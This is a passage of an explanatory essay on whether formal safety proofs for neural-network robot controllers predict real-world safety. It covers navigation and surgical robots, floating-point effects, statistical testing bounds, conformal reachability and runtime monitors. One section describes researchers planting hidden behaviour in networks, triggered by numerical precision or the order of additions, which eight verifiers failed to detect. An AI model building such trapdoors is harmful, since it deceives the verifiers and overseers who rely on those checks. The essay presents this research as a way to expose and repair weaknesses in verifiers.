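He and colleagues take the steady safety rate as a sign that the policy kept its verified margins in the real world. But collisions became almost five times as common, and the safety rate did not reflect this increase. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to factors such as sensor noise and delays in the robot's response. The check allows for small sensor errors but assumes that the robot carries out each action immediately. The simulated robot was also a different model, a Turtlebot3.

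Some of the increase could be chance. The simulated results appear to come from only about 50 runs per method (ten routes and five random seeds), so 1.7% is roughly one collision. The 500 real trials are much stronger evidence. A policy with a safety rate above 99% collided in 40 of them (8%).

### Does the safety rate predict collisions?

He and colleagues also compared VIA with six other methods in simulation. TD3 and TD7 ignore cost, RCPO and SAC-Lagrangian limit the average cost, and WCSAC and CVaR-CPO limit the cost of the worst episodes.

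| Method | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO | 4% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | 12% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| TD7 | 12% | not given | 95.1% |
| TD3 | 15% | not given | 98.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | 24% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 36% | 3.52 | 94.3% |

They emphasise the comparison between VIA and RCPO. RCPO had the lowest average cost, but VIA had fewer collisions and a higher safety rate, so they conclude that verification reveals risks that average cost doesn't show. Across the five methods with a reported cost, however, ranking the methods by average cost puts only VIA and RCPO in the wrong order for collisions, and ranking them by safety rate puts only CVaR-CPO and SAC-Lagrangian in the wrong order. Both errors involve differences much smaller than the variation between random seeds, so the table doesn't show that either measure is the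 better predictor.

TD3's results cast more doubt on the safety rate. TD3 collided in 15% of runs, nearly four times as often as RCPO, but its safety rate was a percentage point higher. A version of VIA that limited the average cost of the worst 90% of episodes, instead of the worst 10%, also collided in 12% of runs and had a safety rate of 98.7%.

This can happen because the safety rate is an average over single decisions, and a crash may involve few of them. Suppose a robot crashes after 90 steps and fails the check only on the last two. Its safety rate for that run is still 98%. If 15% of its runs end this way and every state passes in the rest, the overall rate is 99.7%. In the actual experiments, between 85% and 94% of the states passed even in runs that ended in a collision.

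The check also looks only one control interval ahead, so a robot heading into a dead end passes until it is almost touching the wall. The check can also be too strict, because a state fails if any of the nine actions leads to a collision, even if the robot may never take that action. If every failed state led to a crash, a failure rate of 0.8% per state would mean that about half of all 90-step runs crashed, far more than the 8% on the real robot.

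The percentage of runs that contain at least one failed state would probably be more informative than the percentage of states that fail. From their existing results, He and colleagues could calculate this percentage and check whether those runs end in collisions more often. It would still cover only the states the robot visited, but long stretches of easy driving would no longer hide a dangerous moment.

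### What a proper test would record

To measure how well verification predicts real behaviour, researchers would have to record the verifier's verdict for each policy and starting region before running the robot. They would then start the robot in regions the verifier had proved safe, regions where it had found a failure, and regions it could not decide. Low speeds and foam obstacles would limit the damage from collisions. If collisions were about equally common from all three kinds of region, the verdicts would have no predictive value on that robot, as seems to have been the case for the racing car.

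Ten runs per policy are too few to show that a policy rarely crashes. A policy that crashes in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of completing ten without a crash. It takes about 300 runs without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below 1%.

The researchers would also need to log the robot's true position, sensor errors and response delays at every step. If a policy with a sound closed-loop proof breaks the requirement, the real system must have departed from the model or started outside the verified region, and the researchers can use the log to find out how. In the racing-car study, the lidar scans revealed how the real system differed from the model, and Waite and colleagues could use them to build a better one.

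The test should also compare the verifier's forecasts with those from ordinary simulation, which usually takes much less computation. Simulations with missing lidar beams correctly ranked four of the racing-car policies, including one that Verisig had proved safe but that then crashed in all ten runs with the surfaces exposed.

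## Can a policy's real-world safety be known before it is deployed?

A proof of safety shows only that one policy meets one written requirement, in one model of the machine and its surroundings, from every state in one starting region, for a fixed number of steps or for all time. CORA's proof for the simulated quadrotor, for example, covers one network, one set of equations for the drone's motion, one box of starting states and five seconds of flight. A real drone that matched all of these conditions would meet the requirement, but no real drone matches them exactly. The value of the proof therefore depends on how large the differences are and whether anyone can measure them before the drone flies.

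### Where the assumptions fail

A policy that has been proved safe can still fail if one physical constant in the proof is wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy stops a car safely from 20 m/s when it starts 30 metres from a wall. The proof is correct if the brakes provide 8 m/s², because the car then stops in 25 metres. On a wet road, the same brakes might provide only 4 m/s². The car would then need 50 metres to stop and would hit the wall at almost 13 m/s. A half-second delay in the brakes would also cause a crash, even on a dry road. The check of the VIA navigation robot assumed no such delay.

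Proofs that allow for sensor errors usually assume that the errors are small. An allowance of one centimetre covers ordinary noise, but not lidar beams lost on shiny surfaces. Such lost beams made racing cars crash in a real hallway, even though their driving policies had been proved safe.

The starting region may also exclude states that the machine will encounter. CORA could prove the CartPole policy safe only after the starting box was cut to 2.6% of its original volume, and the proof doesn't cover a cart that starts in the rest. A machine can also leave the verified states during a run, for example when someone bumps into a robot.

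The written requirement is harder to check than any of these, because no measurement shows that a rule is missing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained policies for a simulated surgical robot that lifts fat away from a kidney to expose a tumour. They wrote eleven rules, each limiting how far the instrument may move in one direction during one phase of the operation. During training, they penalised some policies for leaving the safe workspace in any direction and others for crossing only some of the limits. They then used a verifier to measure each policy's violating share on every rule.

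| Rules used in training | Highest share on those rules | Highest share on the other rules | Average over all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 24.4% | – | 3.1% |
| First three | 0% | 100% | 14.5% |
| Next three | 14.3% | 100% | 19.7% |
| Last five | 1.6% | 86.7% | 15.2% |
| None | – | 91.4% | 27.0% |

Pore and colleagues write that the policies trained on some of the rules never violated those rules, but their figures contain two exceptions, the 14.3% and the 1.6%. The policy trained on all eleven rules also did badly on one of them, which they link to the spinal column.

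The results on rules the policies were not trained on matter more for this question. The policy trained on the first three rules obeyed them everywhere but broke another rule in every state of the region checked. If the designers had thought of only those three rules, the verifier would have found no violations. The researchers suggest that learning to satisfy some limits may push the instrument past others, though they did not establish the cause.

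Even the full list of eleven rules omits contact with soft tissue near the tumour, which the researchers deliberately ignored. The rules protect hard structures such as the ribs and spine, so a policy with a violating share of zero on all eleven could still injure that soft tissue.

### The network as the computer runs it

The gap between the exact numbers in a verifier's model and the rounded ones in a computer can change a network's behaviour completely. In single precision, a common format that uses 32 bits per number, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and

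$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0.$$

The answer is 1 in double precision, which uses 64 bits, and also in single precision if the computer does the subtraction first. The order of the additions in a long sum can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once, so the same network can give different outputs on two machines.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to attack verifiers. They added neurons to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These neurons compute sums like the one above, and the result switches a hidden behaviour on or off. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. On a graphics processor, one version failed when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received ten at a time.

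The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would have found the hidden behaviour. Every verifier missed both the version that responds to numerical precision and the hardest of the three versions that respond to the order in which numbers are added. The hidden behaviour in that last version never appeared in the eight environments tested, although some orders of addition would trigger it. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still be about the ideal network rather than the one that runs.

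These networks were built as traps, so the results don't show how often rounding matters in a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested three ordinarily trained image classifiers with a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. The certifier guarantees that no change to an image below a given size alters the network's answer. Murray found false guarantees, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. His search found none at the standard sizes for these models, which are 0.141 to 0.3.

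Murray then altered the weights by adding a million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and making the output layer subtract the effect. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but rounding leaves large errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Of the 9,549 test images certified at the standard size, 24 now had a neighbour that the network classified differently. For the other two models, the search found counterexamples to 2.5% and 7.9% of the guarantees.

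For a policy trained in the ordinary way, a missing lidar beam is therefore probably a greater danger than rounding, but rounding is a real concern for someone who downloads a policy from a stranger. However, both experiments used image classifiers, and the danger from rounding grows when a computer stores numbers with fewer digits. At half precision (16 bits), Murray found false guarantees for changes of 0.0004 to 0.009.

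Both papers also suggest a remedy. Szász and colleagues show that a standard bounding method becomes sound for the deployed network if the deployment always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order and rounding. They do not offer a general verifier. Murray built a certifier that calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires that much extra margin. It rejects all the false guarantees he had found, takes milliseconds per image and has little downside on most of his models. So far it handles only fully connected networks.

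### What testing can establish

A test on the real machine needs no model of the physics, the sensors or the arithmetic. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on each run. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is larger than the value that makes this chance 5%, a clean record would be surprising. Solving for that value gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$. After $n$ runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

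| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 25 million | 12 in 100 million |

The last row matches the rare CartPole failure from the VESPA experiments. Each run lasts four seconds, so the test would take more than three years of continuous running on a physical cart.

A single failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If the developer then retrains the policy, the count of test runs has to restart from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

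Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety when the policy was chosen from many candidates. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. A developer who tests 100 such policies can expect about five to pass by luck, so the chosen policy needs a fresh test.

The test runs must also resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 runs on dry floors without a crash, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its crash rate. In use, 10% of its runs are on wet floors, where it crashes half the time. Its true crash rate is then at least 5%, fifty times the bound. Another 30,000 dry runs without a crash would lower the bound to 0.009% without changing the true rate. The bound is valid for dry floors, but the tests provide no evidence about conditions they did not include.

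The assumption that test runs are independent fails in the same way. If a team does all its runs on one afternoon, with one battery and one lighting level, the runs share whatever was unusual about that afternoon. Three hundred such runs may provide little more evidence about other days than one run would.

### A learned model with measured errors

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. Its method, ReCORS, is meant for machines without a known physical model. A neural network learns to predict the next state from recorded runs, and a statistical technique called *conformal prediction* measures how far off its predictions may be.

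Conformal prediction bounds a new prediction error by ranking earlier ones. Suppose engineers record 999 new runs of the policy and compare the network's predicted position after 20 steps with the actual one. They sort the 999 errors, and the 900th smallest is 4 centimetres. If the next run comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no more than 4 centimetres. This holds for any physics and any network, although a poor network produces wide bounds.

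A safety check needs the error bounds to hold at every step of a run at once. One way to ensure this is to divide the permitted 10% miss rate equally among the steps. Over 50 steps, each bound may then fail in only 0.2% of runs, so it is close to the largest recorded error. The other way is to score each run by its largest weighted error at any step and rank the scores. Ma and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave almost the same result.

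The rest is a reachability check. For a given starting state, the model predicts the state at each step, and the error bound turns every prediction into a small region around it. The starting state passes if none of these regions touches an unsafe state. Ma and colleagues repeat this for $N$ random starting states. If a share $v$ of them passes, their theorem gives

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge \left(v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

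The square root accounts for chance variation in which $N$ starting states are drawn. $\alpha$ is the share of runs that may leave the error bounds, and $\delta$ is the chance that the sample of starting states is unrepresentative.

The experiments used $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes the square root 0.03. Even if every starting state passes, the guarantee is only $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 83%, so no policy can be certified to fail in fewer than about one run in six.

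The method already needs 1,000 recorded runs to set its error bounds. If none of those runs broke the safety requirement, simply counting failures would give a stronger result, since the $3/n$ rule would put the failure rate below 0.3%. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 0.9, because the theorem treats every run that leaves its error bounds as a possible crash. In practice, a robot that ends up 5 centimetres from its predicted position instead of 4 is usually still safe.

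The theorem also assumes that the error bounds hold with 90% probability from *each* starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over starting states, so the failures could be concentrated among the states that passed the check. A slightly weaker guarantee still holds, which subtracts 0.1 from the share of starting states that passed the check instead of multiplying that share by 0.9.

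ReCORS is more useful for training policies. It rewards the policy for keeping the predicted regions away from unsafe states, and it lengthens the horizon in stages, much as Wu and colleagues did with known physics. Ma and colleagues compared it with five other safe reinforcement learning algorithms in seven simulated settings. On CartPole, none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second, while the ReCORS policy kept a high guaranteed probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps. In the drone tasks, two of the other algorithms also had long guarantees, but their drones had learned to hover in place and barely moved toward the goal. On other tasks, some algorithms earned more reward than ReCORS, but all of these had much weaker guarantees.

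All of this happened in simulation, where the test runs came from exactly the same source as the calibration runs. A real robot's tyres wear down, so the errors measured during calibration no longer match those in new runs. The method also assumes that the policy observes the whole state, which would rule out a lidar robot that doesn't measure its own speed. Ma and colleagues name this assumption as the most important open problem.

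### Weighting failures by how often they come up

Engineers who certify ordinary software often ask how likely it is to fail in normal use. The answer depends on the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to neural network classifiers. It estimates the chance that a network makes an error on a random input from actual use by combining the profile with evidence of how robust the network is in different parts of its input space.

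A small example with the lidar robot shows what the weighting does:

| Situation | Share of decisions in use | Violating share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Doorway | 4.9% | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
| Cluttered corner | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |

The total is about 0.0055%, or one unsafe decision in 18,000. If the three regions had equal volume, the unweighted average violating share would be 1.67%, about 300 times as high. The weighted figure is accurate only if the estimated shares of use are accurate. If a new owner keeps more furniture and 1% of decisions occur in cluttered corners, the total rises about ninefold, although the policy hasn't changed.

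Retraining a policy, unlike retraining a classifier, can change its operational profile as well as its violating shares, so engineers have to estimate both again.

A proof can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a verifier proves a policy safe from starting states that account for 99% of runs. Engineers can then run all their tests from the states that account for the other 1%. If 300 of these runs produce no failure, the failure rate from those states is below 1%, and the overall rate is below 0.01%. Without the proof, reaching the same figure would take about 30,000 runs. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the proof's assumptions hold on the real machine, so some tests from the proved region are still worth doing.

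In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) model a whole robot as a Markov chain, which lists the system's possible conditions and the probability of moving from each to the others. A program then calculates the probability of failure and how it changes as environmental disturbances grow. The second calculation is useful before deployment, when nobody knows exactly how strong disturbances such as wind will be. They also find that standard reinforcement learning does not improve these dependability properties, so designers have to include them in the training objective.

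### Checking the assumptions after deployment

Some assumptions can be tested only once the machine is in use. A *runtime monitor* is a program that compares what happens with what the proof assumed. Suppose a proof for the system $x' = 0.5x + w$ covers disturbances $w$ of up to 0.1 in size. From $x = 0.4$, the next state should lie between 0.1 and 0.3. If the sensors measure 0.35, the disturbance was 0.15 and the proof no longer applies. The monitor can then hand control to a cautious fallback controller or stop the machine.

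This turns an unknown error in the model into an event that someone can plan for, but it doesn't always leave enough time to respond. If a car first detects the wet road when it brakes 30 metres from the wall, it can no longer avoid a crash. A better monitor would estimate tyre grip from earlier, gentler braking and lower the speed limit before the car came near a wall. A monitor that depends on the same lidar as the policy won't detect a wall that the lidar misses.

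Engineers also have to choose how sensitive the monitor should be. If ordinary disturbances exceed the assumed limit on one step in a thousand, a robot that acts ten times a second will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but makes safety harder to prove, because the proof must cover larger disturbances.

Manganaris and colleagues expect this combination to be the most practical one for long tasks in uncertain surroundings. They think models learned or refined while the system is running could support probabilistic guarantees that cover only a short time ahead. For the surgical robot, Pore and colleagues similarly planned to run the verifier during the operation to block undesirable actions.

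### Small controllers and large agents

Closed-loop proofs are still limited to small networks with known physics, and most cover only a few seconds. Many advanced robot policies now use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and Manganaris and colleagues describe such policies as often opaque to current tools. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which makes bounds loose. If two numbers are always equal and lie between $-1$ and 1, their product can't be negative, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $-1$. Marzari and colleagues add that a transformer's output depends on a history of varying length, so checking a box of current states isn't enough. The only transformer tool in their 2026 table checks single decisions, and they rate it as not ready for reinforcement learning policies. Closed-loop proofs also need equations for the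 environment, and nobody has equations for how a company or the internet will respond to an agent that writes programs or sends messages.

### How much assurance is enough?

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of argument to AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Each system would come with a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The approach is most attractive for systems that could do great harm in a single failure, because testing can't establish extremely low failure rates.

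Critics object that no world model will be good enough. Careful safety proofs have already failed, or would fail, because of wet roads and shiny walls, which are simple compared with a city or a hospital. Marzari and colleagues list inaccurate models, disturbances and changing conditions among the open problems even for robot policies.

Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is conservative. A proof that covers every braking strength from 4 to 8 m/s² holds on both wet and dry roads, but the car then has to keep 50 metres of clearance at 20 m/s, even on days when 25 metres would be enough. The reply works only if the ranges can be wide enough to include what will happen and still leave the system free to do something useful. This is possible for a braking car, but it is hard to see what the ranges would be for a system that negotiates with people or writes software,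 so the objection seems much stronger there.

Critics also dispute the specification, doubting that anyone can define harm mathematically. Supporters can answer that many specific harms can be defined precisely. Proving that "the instrument stays away from the spine" is worthwhile even if the proof doesn't cover other injuries. But a set of such rules protects only against the harms it lists, which was true of the surgical robot's three rules and would have been true of eleven.

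In their work on classifiers, Dong and colleagues argue that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk, so the goal should be to show that the probability of a violation is below a required threshold rather than to reach certainty. They derive the threshold for each component from the safety target for the whole system, and suggest comparing that target with the safety record of human operators or existing machines. They present the evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the tests and analyses that support it.

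However, some thresholds are far too strict to verify by testing. To show directly that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years.

Engineers avoid this by dividing the claim into parts. If a policy makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and a separate fallback fails to correct one such error in 1,000, the combined rate is one accident in 10 million hours. About 30,000 hours of testing for the policy and 3,000 trials for the fallback can establish the two separate rates. Multiplying them is valid only if the fallback is no more likely to fail when the policy has just made an error. If both depend on the same lidar and it misses a wall, both can fail at once, and the true rate could be close to one accident in 10,000 hours.
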